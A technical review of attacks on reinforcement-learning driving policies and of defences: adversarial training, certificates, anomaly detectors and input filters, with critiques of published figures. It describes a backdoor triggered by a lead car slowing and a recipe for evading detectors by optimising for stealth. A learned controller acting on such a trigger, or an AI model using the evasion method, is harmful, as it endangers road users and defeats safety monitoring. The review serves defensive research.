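The driver of the car ahead can trigger the backdoor just by slowing down at the right distance. In one run, the gap was 2.17 metres and the speeds were 3.99 and 2.23 m/s. The controlled car accelerated at 0.78 m/s² and hit the car ahead a second later, whereas the original policy braked at 2.98 m/s² and avoided it. The attack worked in all 20 runs with different starting traffic. Wang and colleagues call it an insurance attack because in many countries the driver behind is always at fault.

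Without the trigger, the altered policy earned an average total reward of 468.2, compared with 469.2 for the original, so ordinary testing would hardly distinguish the two. Another trigger made the car brake and then accelerate, which brought back the traffic jams the car was supposed to prevent.

The sensor readings in these attacks are true, so neither a digital signature nor a comparison between sensors would reveal anything wrong. A safety filter is more likely to stop these attacks than ones that use false readings. The stopping-distance check from the earlier example would require a gap of about 6 metres before allowing that acceleration, so it would have blocked it at 2.17 metres. It would not stop the congestion attack, because gentle braking with 13 metres of clear road ahead passes the check.

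## Training the driver against an attacker

Developers can also use *adversarial training*, in which the driving policy practises in a simulator while an adversary falsifies its observations. The policy therefore encounters false readings before it drives on a road. This approach has produced the best published success rates on the left-turn task under attack, but the rates are hard to compare and a few look wrong.

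### The training loop

Training usually alternates between two phases. In the first, the program freezes the driver and trains the adversary. The adversary receives the true observation, chooses errors within the perturbation bound and earns a reward when the driver does badly. In the second, the program freezes the adversary and trains the driver, which receives only the false observations but earns rewards based on what really happens on the road.

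Suppose the adversary learns that adding 5 metres to the gap in front of an oncoming car makes the driver turn too early. After several crashes, the driver learns to wait for a gap 5 metres longer. That attack no longer works, so the adversary has to find another, such as understating the oncoming car's speed.

In its simplest form, the loop tries to solve

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{with} \quad a_t = \pi\big(o_t + \nu(o_t)\big), \quad |\nu_i(o_t)| \le \epsilon$$

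where $\pi$ is the driver's policy and $\nu$ is the adversary's rule for choosing errors. For any given driver, the inner minimum is the return under the most damaging errors. The outer maximum selects the driver for which this worst case is least bad.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, formalized the problem as a *state-adversarial Markov decision process*. It adds to an ordinary Markov decision process an adversary that can replace each observation with another from an allowed set around the true one, without changing the true state. They proved that in this setting a policy that acts partly at random can beat every policy that doesn't, and that sometimes no policy is best in every state.

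Suppose a left turn is safe with a gap of 40 metres but not with 30, and the attacker can shift the measured gap by 10 metres, making each gap look like the other. A driver that acts on the reading will then turn at 30 metres and wait at 40. One that always waits is safe but never gets across, and one that chooses at random is right half the time in either case. No training can teach a driver to distinguish two situations that the attacker can swap, so a robust driver has to give something up, often speed.

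### Penalising a change of action

The obvious method is to attack the policy during training. Early versions worked badly. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, ordinary PPO scored 3,168 without an attack and 733 under the strongest one. When Zhang and colleagues attacked half of the training steps, the policy scored 174 without an attack, and when they attacked every step, it scored 6. In the video game Pong, a DQN trained on attacked images still lost by the maximum margin under attack, as an ordinary DQN did.

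Their alternative penalises the policy for acting differently on true and false observations:

$$\max_{\pi}\ J(\pi) - \kappa\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i| \le \epsilon} D\big(\pi(o),\, \pi(o+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

Here $J$ is the expected return, $D$ measures how much the two actions (or action probabilities) differ, and $\kappa$ sets the weight of the penalty. For a DQN, only a change in the top-ranked action matters. In the earlier highway example, "keep lane" led "change left" by 0.2, and the worst combination of errors cut that margin by 0.225, so the penalty would be 0.025. Training reduces the penalty until "keep lane" stays slightly ahead even under the worst errors.

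With this penalty, the Pong DQN kept its perfect score under attack. On Hopper, PPO's score under the strongest attack rose from 733 to between 1,224 and 1,403, depending on how the program searched for the worst errors. Its score without an attack also rose slightly.

The theory supports the penalty less strongly than these results do. Zhang and colleagues proved that an attacker can reduce the return by at most a constant times the largest change in the action probabilities. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, that constant is about 19,800, but the return can't exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if the probabilities change by less than about half a percentage point.

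The penalty also has a drawback. Because an observation that is false in one situation is true in another, a policy that ignores a false 10-metre change in the gap will respond less to a real one.

### Attackers trained against the finished driver

A frozen driver is a fixed part of the attacker's environment, so training an attacker against it is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, used this approach to build an attack that needs no access to the policy's weights. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, a policy trained with the penalty scored 3,412 under the strongest earlier attack and 2,511 under the learned attack.

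A defence has to be tested against an attacker trained to defeat it. Defensive training changes where a policy is weak, so an attack designed for another policy may miss the new weaknesses. A high score under an old attack can mean that the policy is robust or only that the attack is poorly matched to it.

They then alternated between training the driver and training the learned adversary. The table gives average scores on Ant, and its last column gives the lowest score under six types of attack.

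| Training method | No attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5,687 | −872 |
| Practice against an older gradient attack | 3,469 | −672 |
| Penalty only | 4,292 | 2,511 |
| Alternating training | 4,894 | 33 |
| Alternating training, memory and penalty | 5,359 | 3,765 |

Alternating training alone did little on this task. Combining it with memory worked best, which makes sense because a driver under attack can't observe the true state. If the reported gap jumps from 30 metres to 35 while the car is closing in, a policy can detect the contradiction only if it remembers recent readings.

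Zhang and colleagues also ran a more thorough evaluation than the driving studies that followed. They trained 21 policies for each method, attacked all of them, and reported the one with median robustness. The strongest attack was the most damaging of hundreds of separately built adversaries.

### From lower rewards to crashes

Xiangkun He, Chen Lv and co-workers at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore applied these ideas to driving. *Robust Lane Change Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) introduced OARL, their observation-adversarial method for lane changes. Xiangkun He and colleagues then set up an explicit zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The adversary chose observation errors that changed the driver's action probabilities as much as possible, and also disturbed the traffic's response. The researchers combined this game with the safety mask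 that blocks risky manoeuvres.

In normal highway traffic, the attack raised PPO's collisions from 1.3 to 9.0 per ten test drives, and SAC's from 0.3 to 4.1. OARL's hardly changed, at 0.70 without the attack and 0.74 with it. But without an attack, OARL crashed more than twice as often as ordinary SAC.

The masked method never crashed, and its action probabilities barely changed under attack. This stability may reflect a limit of the attack. The adversary learns from changes in the probabilities, and in one example the policy gave its chosen action a probability of 100.00%, which leaves the adversary almost nothing to learn from. A different kind of attack might still have found a weakness.

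He and colleagues also ran the policies on a small real vehicle in an empty 8-by-8-metre indoor space. The vehicle was supposed to drive straight, and halfway through the run the software began adding errors to its readings. All five DQN-type policies, all five SAC policies, four of the five PPO policies and one of the five OARL policies turned off course. None of the five policies trained with the newer method did. With no other vehicles around, the safety mask presumably had little to block, so this small test is better evidence for the training than the highway results are.

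A zero-sum adversary has its own weakness, because it can lower the driver's reward almost as much by stopping the car as by causing a crash. In the earlier left-turn example, the driver earned 13.0 by crossing safely and −0.13 by crashing at once. If the adversary keeps the car still until time runs out, the driver earns 0. The adversary has then achieved 99% of the possible reduction in reward without a crash, and stopping a car is probably easier than timing a collision. A driver that practises against such an adversary may learn mostly how not to be slowed down.

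In *Trustworthy autonomous driving via defense-aware robust reinforcement learning against worst-case observational perturbations*, He, Huang and Lv (2024) aimed the attack at safety violations such as collisions instead. Their method, DARRL, trains the driver to maximise its return while keeping the policy change and the added safety cost caused by the attack within set limits. They tested it on a highway, an on-ramp and an intersection. According to Fan and colleagues, DARRL's attacker works out the worst error for one time step at a time, so it can't plan a crash several steps ahead.

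Rewarding the adversary only for crashes makes the game *general-sum*, meaning that the two sides' rewards no longer cancel out. This fits driving better, but the driver's equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees it a minimum return whatever the opponent does, as it would in a zero-sum game.

### IGCARL and its two constraints

Fan and colleagues published IGCARL, short for intelligent general-sum constrained adversarial reinforcement learning, in October 2025. Its adversary is a SAC policy that receives a reward of 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. As in *Sharpening the Spear*, the adversary chooses an acceleration, and the iterative gradient method finds input errors that push the driver toward it. (The printed formula has the wrong sign, presumably a misprint, and would push the driver away from the chosen acceleration.) Because the adversary learns from whole drives, it can set up a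 crash over several steps.

The driver maximises its usual reward under two constraints:

$$C_1:\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{i} Q_i^{\text{adv}}\big(o, \pi(o)\big)\Big] \le 0.01 \qquad C_2:\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\big|\pi(o) - \pi(\tilde o)\big|^2\Big] \le 0.01$$

The first constraint, $C_1$, reuses the adversary's two critic networks, which estimate how much collision reward the adversary can expect after a given acceleration. This estimate approximates the probability of a crash. It is not exact, partly because SAC adds a bonus for randomness to its values. $C_1$ requires the estimate to average less than about 1% over the actions the driver chooses on true observations. This is meant to stop a driver that has trained on false readings from misjudging true ones.

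$C_2$, like the penalty above, limits how far the driver's action may differ between true and false observations. If the acceleration is scaled to run from −1 to 1, the limit allows a typical difference of 0.1, or 0.76 m/s². If the limit held in every situation and the attacker could change each input by up to 0.05, the driver would be extremely sluggish. At least one input would have to change by 1.0 to take the driver from full braking to full acceleration, which for a distance could mean 200 metres. In practice the limit applies only on average, so the driver can still react sharply in a few situations, which an attacker will look for.

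Two Lagrange multipliers enforce the limits, as in ordinary constrained training. The table gives success rates on the left turn when the adversary could interfere at every step.

| Policy | No attack | $\epsilon$ = 0.01 | $\epsilon$ = 0.03 | $\epsilon$ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 41.3% | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| SAC | 100% | 99.2% | 35.4% | 6.5% |
| Constrained SAC | 100% | 98.5% | 16.8% | 4.8% |
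| DARRL | 98.5% | 97.4% | 57.3% | 68.2% |
| IGCARL | 100% | 96.0% | 74.5% | 87.2% |

At 0.05, the undefended policies almost always crash or fail to finish. Constrained SAC does no better, because it learned to limit crashes only on true observations. Adversarial training helps a great deal, although IGCARL still crashes in 12.8% of drives.

At a bound of 0.01, plain SAC does better than IGCARL, but the difference is within the variation between runs, so the defence brought no measurable benefit. This bound is an error of only 2 metres at the likely scaling of 200 metres. On this evidence, a developer who expects only small errors would have little reason to use IGCARL, at least with SAC.

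Without an attack, IGCARL was only slightly slower than constrained SAC, the fastest method. It averaged 12.57 m/s, about 4% less than constrained SAC's 13.12 m/s. Fan and colleagues give the loss as 2.5%, which matches a comparison of IGCARL's speed under attack with constrained SAC's speed without one.

Fan and colleagues also measured how much small errors changed each policy's acceleration at five sample observations. TD3 was the steadiest of the other methods, yet it succeeded in only 5.3% of drives at a bound of 0.05. A policy can be stable at the few points tested and still fail over a whole drive, which is a reason not to rely on the consistency penalty alone. They illustrated each constraint with an example drive but did not measure the success rate with either one removed, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

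### CARRL and sparse attacks

An adversary that interferes at every step leaves the driver with few true observations to learn from. Wei and colleagues argue that dangerous moments are rare and that training should concentrate on them. Their January 2026 method, criticality-aware robust reinforcement learning (CARRL), lets the adversary interfere in at most 5 steps out of a maximum of 30. The adversary is again rewarded only for causing failures, so it has to choose the steps where interference is most likely to cause one.

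This creates a shortage of attacked examples. In a full 30-step drive, at most a sixth of the records come from attacked steps, so a random batch of 64 would contain about 11 attacked records. CARRL keeps attacked and unattacked steps in separate replay memories and draws 32 records from each. The driver, a SAC policy, therefore trains on attacked steps about three times as often, without the adversary attacking more.

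CARRL also limits how much an attack can change the driver's action probabilities, but only on attacked steps. On other steps the true and false observations are identical, so the change is zero. If the change were averaged over a whole drive, these zeros would make a sixfold violation on the attacked steps look acceptable. The limit is fairly tight. If the attack shifts only the average acceleration, the shift must typically stay below half the standard deviation of the driver's random variation.

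| Policy | No attack | $\epsilon$ = 0.03 | $\epsilon$ = 0.05 | $\epsilon$ = 0.07 | Speed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 17.8% | 12.7% | 10.0% | 12.97 m/s |
| SAC | 89.2% | 43.0% | 12.8% | 9.2% | 12.81 m/s |
| Constrained SAC | 96.3% | 68.0% | 48.2% | 38.7% | 12.68 m/s |
| DARRL | 81.7% | 48.2% | 42.2% | 34.8% | 12.73 m/s |
| CARRL | 100% | 96.3% | 95.6% | 61.3% | 10.98 m/s |

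At 0.03 and 0.05, CARRL succeeded much more often than PPO, which failed in more than four out of five drives under the same attack. CARRL kept its lead in lighter and heavier traffic. Its success rate dropped sharply at 0.07, which suggests that the driver has learned a safety margin that is too small for larger errors.

Part of that margin comes from lower speed. CARRL drives about 15% more slowly than PPO, which shortens its stopping distance under full braking from 11.1 to 7.9 metres. Wei and colleagues consider the lower speed justified by the gain in safety, but it is unclear how much of that gain comes from the training and how much from driving more slowly. One way to test this would be to lower PPO's top speed until it also averaged 11 m/s, and then attack it in the same way.

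### Problems with the numbers

The two papers' headline figures measure different things. Fan and colleagues report that IGCARL improves the success rate by "at least 27.9%". This is a relative gain (87.17 divided by 68.17), equal to 19.0 percentage points. It is not a minimum, because DARRL did slightly better than IGCARL at a bound of 0.01. Wei and colleagues report that CARRL lowers the collision rate by at least 22.66%, which is a difference in percentage points (61.33 minus 38.67, at a bound of 0.07). The relative reduction is 37%, compared with 60% for IGCARL against DARRL at a bound of 0.05.

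These results do not show whether IGCARL or CARRL is better. Wei and colleagues did not include IGCARL in their comparison, although the two papers share several authors. CARRL also faced an attacker limited to five steps.

A more serious problem is that IGCARL's success rate was almost 13 points higher at a bound of 0.05 than at 0.03. An attacker allowed errors of up to 0.05 can always stay within 0.03, so the worst case can't improve as the bound grows. The increase is also far larger than the variation between IGCARL's runs, which is under 2 points. DARRL's success rate rose by 11 points, but its result at 0.03 varied by 23 points between runs, so that increase could be chance.

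One explanation is that Fan and colleagues trained a separate driver for each bound, though they don't say whether they did. If so, the driver trained at 0.05 might well be better at 0.03 too, and they should have tested it there. The other explanation is that the adversary at 0.05 didn't find the most damaging errors. If the same driver faced both attacks, its true success rate at 0.05 is no higher than 74.5%. More generally, a success rate under attack is an upper limit on robustness, because a better attacker can only lower it.

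DARRL's results also differ between the papers. Its success rate without an attack is 98.5% in one and 81.7% in the other, on nearly the same task. At a bound of 0.05, it succeeded in 68.2% of drives against an attacker that could interfere at every step, but in 42.2% against one limited to five steps. The first attacker could have made the same attacks as the second, so it should have done at least as much damage. Constrained SAC shows the expected pattern, succeeding in 4.8% of drives against the first attacker and 48.2% against the second. DARRL's 42.2% varied by 24 points between runs, so luck in training may explain much of the difference, but either way DARRL is an unreliable baseline for measuring progress.

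CARRL's spread is suspiciously small. Wei and colleagues describe five training runs with 500 test episodes each, so every average success rate should be a multiple of 0.04%, but the 61.33% reported at a bound of 0.07 is not. That average and the reported spread of 0.29 points do match three tests of 200 episodes with success rates of 61.5%, 61.5% and 61.0%. Chance alone would normally make such tests differ by about 3 points, so they probably shared much of the same traffic and perhaps the same policy. The small spread is therefore poor evidence that another training run would do as well.

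The main finding holds despite these problems, because gains of 40 points or more over ordinary policies are too large for odd test counts to explain. But the problems make the ranking of the defended methods uncertain.

### Attacks the driver did not practise against

Wei and colleagues also removed the limit of five attacked steps and let the adversary interfere throughout the drive. They compared CARRL with a version of itself trained against this kind of attacker. Surprisingly, CARRL had 26.83% fewer collisions, though its success rate was 6.5% lower. They attribute the other version's collisions to a lack of true observations during training. That fits the 2020 results on Hopper, where attacking every training step was even worse than attacking half of them.

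If both figures are percentage points, like the paper's other comparisons, about 33 more drives in 100 ended with neither a crash nor a completed turn. The car presumably stopped or crept forward until time ran out. This is better than crashing, but a car stopped in a junction is also a hazard, and an adversary rewarded only for crashes is not trained to create that hazard.

DARRL fared worse in the CARLA tests by Xiong and Chang. It crashed in 2.8% of episodes without an attack, 18.6% under learned delays and 32.2% under gradient-based errors. The result for delays is easy to understand, since DARRL's training used invented errors rather than old readings. The result for gradient-based errors is much harder to explain, because DARRL should be good at resisting them, yet it crashed almost twice as often as ordinary SAC.

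The DARRL in this test was a reimplementation, and Xiong and Chang say that every driving policy they tested was trained on clean observations. If that includes DARRL, the driver never practised against an attacker, and the result is not evidence against adversarial training. (The 32.2% and 18.6% figures also don't correspond to whole numbers of crashes in the 250 episodes they describe.) Even so, a defence against one kind of false data may not work against another. A developer could add delayed readings to the adversary's options during training, but would then need to test the driver against a different kind of attack.

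Xiong and Chang at least followed the right procedure, freezing each driver before training the attacker against it. Fan et al. and Wei et al. do not specify whether the attacker in their final tests was new or left over from training. A leftover attacker would make the driver look safer than it is, because the driver has had thousands of episodes to adapt to it. A stricter test would train several new attackers from different random starting points against each finished driver and report the worst result.

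No one appears to have independently replicated IGCARL or CARRL. Xiaolin Chang of Beijing Jiaotong University co-wrote both papers and the delay study. DARRL comes from a different group, so the Beijing tests are the closest thing to an outside check on it, but their results differ even on how well it drives without an attack.

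## Proving bounds, detecting false data and falling back

A success rate under attack covers only the attacks that researchers have tested. Some defences instead come with a *certificate*, a mathematical proof that holds for every false observation within a stated bound. Others try to detect or filter out false data, and some hand control to a simpler system when an alarm goes off.

### Choosing the action with the best worst case

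Lütjens, Everett and How (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added a worst-case calculation to a finished DQN without retraining it. Suppose the network receives the observation $\tilde o$, and an attacker may have changed input $i$ by up to $\epsilon_i$. The true observation then lies within $\epsilon_i$ of the received one, and the lowest value an action could have is

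$$Q_L(\tilde o,a) = \min_{|o_i-\tilde o_i|\le\epsilon_i} Q(o,a)$$

The car takes the action with the highest $Q_L$ instead of the highest $Q$. Each input has its own error bound, so an engineer can allow for large errors in a position received by radio and none in the car's own speed.

This method shares the abbreviation CARRL with the criticality-aware training by Wei and colleagues, but the two are unrelated. Wei and colleagues train a new driver, while this "worst-case rule" only changes how an existing network picks its action.

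Suppose a car is waiting to turn across oncoming traffic and measures a gap of 40 metres, which is $x = 0.40$ in scaled units. With a bound of 0.05, the true gap is between 35 and 45 metres. A toy network has one hidden unit, $h = \max(0,\ 10x - 3.7)$, and two outputs:

$$Q(\text{go}) = 6 + 10h \qquad Q(\text{wait}) = 7.6 + x$$

At the measured gap, "go" is worth 9.0 and "wait" 8.0, so an ordinary DQN chooses "go". But if the true gap is 35 metres, $h$ is zero and "go" is worth only 6.0, while "wait" is worth 7.95, so the worst-case rule chooses "wait".

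In a real network, finding the exact minimum takes too long while driving, because every hidden unit has a bend at zero and the number of combinations to check multiplies with each unit. Lütjens and colleagues replace each bend with a straight line that never lies above it. In the example, $10x - 3.7$ runs from −0.2 to 0.8, and the line is 0.8 times that quantity. At 35 metres the line gives −0.16, although a real hidden unit can't go below zero, so the guaranteed lower bound for "go" is 4.4 instead of 6.0. The decision stays the same. If the alternative had a worst case of 5.0, though, the car would go under the exact rule but not under the approximate one, so loose bounds make the car more cautious than it needs to be.

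Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added a certificate that bounds the value lost through this caution. A similar line above the bend gives an upper bound of 14.0 on the value of "go". Waiting therefore loses at most 6.05 (14.0 − 7.95) compared with the best action, whatever the true gap is.

### What a certificate for one decision is worth

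Everett and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated robot that moved at 1 m/s past one other agent and chose among 11 changes of heading. The network had two layers of 64 units, and the attacker could falsify only the other agent's position. Collisions fell as the rule allowed for larger errors in that position. The reward rose at first but dropped sharply once the allowance exceeded about 0.2 metres. At 2 metres, the robot ran away from the other agent and never reached its goal. On a simpler task, balancing a pole on a cart, an attack cut the score from 200 to 105 and the rule restored it to 200.

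The calculation is fast. A decision took 1.85 milliseconds in the robot task, compared with 0.30 milliseconds for the plain network. Using a slower, tighter bound led to the same action more than 99% of the time when the allowance was below 0.1 metres.

The attacker in these tests assumed it was facing an ordinary DQN. This doesn't weaken the certificate, which covers every error within the bound, but collision rates might be higher than those measured if the attacker knew about the rule. Such an attacker could also exploit the rule's caution to make the car wait. Suppose the true gap in the toy example is 48 metres and the attacker reports 43. An ordinary DQN would still go, but the worst-case rule subtracts another 5 metres, prepares for a gap of 38 and waits.

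The proof also concerns the network's estimates, so if the network wrongly values "go" highly at 35 metres, the certificate can be valid and the car will still crash. Everett and colleagues assume that training has found the correct Q-values, but acknowledge that a real DQN won't learn them exactly.

The proof also does not cover errors beyond the bound, such as a vehicle deleted from the highway table or a reading that is a second old. An engineer could widen the bound to include such cases, but the robot's behaviour at 2 metres suggests what would happen.

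Larger networks are also harder to bound tightly. Computing time grows only in proportion to the network's size, but the straight-line approximations get looser as the allowed error grows, and this looseness carries through every later layer. For the video game Pong, where the input is an image, Everett and colleagues avoided the approximation by testing every possible true position of the ball. A street scene has far too many possibilities to test this way.

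### Certifying a whole drive

If a certificate proves at every step that no permitted error can change the action, the attack has no effect on the drive. In practice, some decisions will not be certified. With five actions and ten uncertified decisions, there are up to $5^{10}$, or nearly 10 million, possible drives to check. Zhang and colleagues raised this difficulty in their 2020 paper on false observations.

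Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, use random noise to get around the network's complexity. They add noise of typical size $\sigma$ to an observation 10,000 times and average the resulting Q-values. The averages can't change quickly when the observation changes, however jagged the network is. The best action is then safe from any error smaller than

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)\right]$$

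where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the averaged values of the best and second-best actions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The size of an error here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all inputs.

In the earlier highway example, "keep lane" was worth 8.3 and "change left" 8.1. If these are the averaged values, with Q-values ranging from 0 to 10 and $\sigma$ equal to 0.1, then $r$ is 0.0038. That allows an error of 38 centimetres in one position if there are no other errors, whereas the four errors that reversed the decision had a combined size of 0.1. If "change left" were worth only 4.0, $r$ would be 0.06, or 6 metres in one position. So the certificate is weakest for close decisions, which are also the easiest to reverse.

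This calculation took 2 to 9 seconds per observation on the researchers' machines, too slow for a car that decides once a second. It is better suited to testing a policy before release.

*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies the same idea to a whole drive. The car adds fresh noise to every observation, and developers count how often it succeeds over many simulated drives. If that share is $p$, and $B$ is the combined size of all the attacker's errors over the drive, the success rate under attack is at least

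$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{B}{\sigma}\right)$$

Suppose the noisy policy succeeds in 95% of drives and $\sigma$ is 0.1, so position errors are typically 10 metres. An attacker who adds 5 metres to one reading at four time steps has a $B$ of 0.1, and the guaranteed success rate is 74%. If the attacker instead changes all 26 inputs of the left-turn task by 0.05 at four steps, $B$ rises to 0.51 and the guarantee falls to 0.03%. The learned adversary in *Sharpening the Spear* had this same allowance, yet more than a third of PPO's left turns still ended without a crash. The guarantee is correct but far too pessimistic to be useful here. More noise would strengthen it, but the car would then have to drive on even worse readings.

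Wu and colleagues compared nine training methods on 30-decision drives in highway-env. The worst-case rule did best when the added noise was small. With heavy noise, RadialRL, which trains on an upper limit of the loss under attack, had the highest guaranteed returns. They also searched every drive an attacker could cause, which gives the tightest guarantee. That search covered only ten decisions and assumed that traffic always responds in the same way. Across all their test environments, searches took from a few hours to five days.

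*CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) trains a DQN specifically to get better certificates. One network learns the task normally. A second learns to imitate the first's choices and to widen the gap between its own top two Q-values, since a wider gap gives a larger $r$. In the pole-balancing task, the guaranteed return was up to twice that of earlier methods. CAMP also did clearly better on highway-env at every noise level, but took about twice as long to train (13.8 hours on a graphics processor instead of 7.0).

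The highway result may be less impressive than it looks. The noise ranged from 0.4 to 2.0, and with highway-env's default scaling, 0.4 means typical errors of 80 metres in position along the road and 32 m/s in speed. A policy can learn very little from such readings and may do best by driving slowly regardless of them. With the package's default reward, driving at 20 m/s in the right-hand lane earns 0.73 of a possible 1 per second. A policy that ignored its inputs would be immune to false data and could have an excellent certificate. Collision rates and speeds would show whether this happened, but the comparison uses returns.

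### Checking readings against each other

A car can compare two sensors that measure the same thing. Suppose the radar's gap readings are typically off by 0.5 metres and the camera's by 2 metres. The two readings then typically differ by 2.1 metres, and an alarm set at three times that difference goes off at 6.2 metres. An attacker who shifts the radar readings by 5 metres would escape most single comparisons. Averaging 20 comparisons would expose the shift, provided the ordinary errors are independent, but at ten readings a second that takes two seconds. The comparison also doesn't show which sensor is wrong, so the car needs a third source that the attacker hasn't reached.

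A detector can also check a single sensor's readings against a model of the vehicle's motion. *Resilient Path Tracking of Autonomous Driving under Few-shot Action Space Attacks* (Wu, Lou and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical detector, which uses the model to predict each reading, squares the difference between reading and prediction, and averages the squares over a sliding window. It raises an alarm when the average exceeds a threshold.

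Suppose the window holds 20 readings and the threshold is 0.25 square metres. Ignoring ordinary noise, a single false reading can be wrong by 2.2 metres ($\sqrt{20 \times 0.25}$) without raising an alarm, or every reading can be wrong by just under half a metre. If each prediction starts from the previous reading, the attacker can add almost half a metre to the error each time. At ten readings a second, the measured gap can be wrong by 5 metres after about a second. Comparing it with the radar's direct measurement of closing speed would probably reveal the attack, so the attacker would have to falsify the speed too or change the gap more slowly.

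A vehicle that receives a V2X message can run some checks on the sender. If the message reports a car 30 metres ahead on an open road and the radar detects nothing there, the receiver should distrust the message. If the signals from several reported vehicles all come from one spot, they probably come from a single transmitter. The receiver could also favour senders whose past reports have matched its own sensors, although senders change pseudonyms, which limits how long such a record can be. These checks don't help much when a message reports a vehicle hidden behind a lorry.

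### Watching the network's internal activity

False inputs may also be detectable from activity inside the policy network. In *Detecting Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues trained a PPO policy on highway-env and recorded the activity of its hidden units during normal driving. They fitted 11 standard anomaly detectors to 500 of these records, without using any attack data.

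Three attacks then forced the policy to brake constantly, to speed up constantly, or to alternate between lane changes. Eight of the 11 detectors separated attacked from normal observations almost perfectly, scoring 1.00 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The lowest score was 0.90.

However, these scores are for the largest errors tested, with a combined size of 3.0 on inputs scaled from 0 to 1. If the observation described five vehicles with four numbers each, the typical error in each number was about two-thirds of its full range. Almost any check should notice that. The attacks also aimed only to change the policy's action, so the attacker took no account of the detector. An informed attacker could search for errors that change the action and keep the hidden activity looking normal, by maximising

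$$F(o+\delta) - c\,D(o+\delta)$$

where $F$ measures progress towards the attacker's chosen action, $D$ is the detector's anomaly score and $c$ sets how much stealth matters. Pintor and colleagues cite Carlini and Wagner, who bypassed ten detectors for image classifiers in 2017. Nobody should assume that this one would survive a similar test.

Another problem is that false alarms may explain part of the fall in crashes. For these results, Pintor and colleagues set the detector to raise a false alarm on 10% of normal observations, and any alarm ended the drive, as if the car had stopped in the emergency lane. A drive could last 40 decisions, so if false alarms are independent, only 1.5% of normal drives of that length would finish without one ($0.9^{40}$). A device that raised alarms at random at the same rate would end the average drive after about ten decisions, and it would also prevent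 many crashes. The comparison should have included how many unattacked drives the detector stopped.

### Why most alarms would be false

Attacks are presumably very rare, so most alarms will be false, even with a good detector. Suppose a car makes a million decisions, which takes about 278 hours at one per second, and that false data affect ten of them and the detector catches all ten.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
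|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99,999 | 10 | 0.01% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 10 | 50% |

For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate has to be as low as the attack rate, here one in 100,000. Pintor and colleagues tested their detectors on 1,000 normal observations. Even with no false alarms, that sample could only show that the rate is below about 0.3%.

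Requiring several alarms in a row helps filter out false alarms. At a 10% false alarm rate, three in a row would occur only 0.1% of the time if they were independent, but they probably aren't, because an unusual traffic situation lasts several seconds and can look abnormal throughout. Waiting also gives a real attack two more seconds to work.

The car's response to an alarm therefore matters as much as the detector. A slightly longer following distance is tolerable several times an hour, but an emergency stop isn't.

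### Cleaning the input

Some defences alter every observation before it reaches the policy, so they don't need to detect an attack. Luu, Kang and colleagues (2024) tested this approach on simulated robots in *On the Perturbed States for Transformed Input-robust Reinforcement Learning*. One version rounded the inputs coarsely, and another, called vector quantisation, replaced them with the nearest entry in a learned list. They found that vector quantisation defended against several kinds of attack.

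Suppose a car rounds gaps to the nearest 10 metres. A true gap of 42 metres and a false one of 44 both become 40, so the attack has no effect. But a true gap of 44 metres and a false one of 46 become 40 and 50, so rounding turns an error of 2 metres into one of 10. An attacker who knows the rounding thresholds can wait until a reading is close to one.

In July 2025, Mohan and colleagues combined three filters for the DQN they had trained on highway-env. The first adds a little random noise to disrupt the attacker's carefully chosen pattern. The second, an autoencoder, is a network trained on 5,000 clean observations to compress an observation and reconstruct it. The third uses principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the main patterns of variation in normal data. The policy receives the average of the three filters' outputs. The table gives collision rates over 100 episodes, with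 errors generated by the one-step gradient method.

| Condition | Highway | Merging |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3% | 1% |
| Attack, no defence | 50% | 69% |
| Attack, random noise | 25% | 39% |
| Attack, autoencoder | 24% | 39% |
| Attack, PCA | 26% | 39% |
| Attack, average of all three | 9% | 2% |

The improvement is far too large to be chance, and the policy needed no retraining. It is still strange that the average does so much better than each of its parts. The random-noise filter leaves the attacker's error in place, so a third of that error always enters the average. Averaging can beat the best single filter only if the filters' remaining errors partly cancel. Mohan and colleagues suggest that each filter compensates for the others' failures, but they offer this as a hypothesis. (As printed, the noise filter also limits every number to between 0 and 1. With highway-env's default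 scaling, this would erase negative values, so that a slower vehicle would appear to match the car's speed.)

The attacker here didn't know about the filters and computed its errors from the policy alone. An informed attacker could include all three filters in the calculation, averaging over the random noise, and look for errors that get past them. PCA, for example, passes any error that resembles normal variation, and a false satellite position that shifts several gaps together might well resemble it. Until someone tests the filters against such an attacker, the 9% and 2% show only that they stop an attack designed for a system without them.

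### Correcting altered steering

Filters on the input can't help when the attacker changes the steering command after the policy has chosen it. For this case, Wu, Lou and colleagues built a path correction system around a conventional driver in CARLA. An ordinary feedback controller steers the car along its planned path. When a detector finds that the car's motion doesn't match a model of how it should move, a second, learned controller adds a correction. This second controller, which the researchers trained against attacks, reduced the deviation from the planned path by up to 78%.

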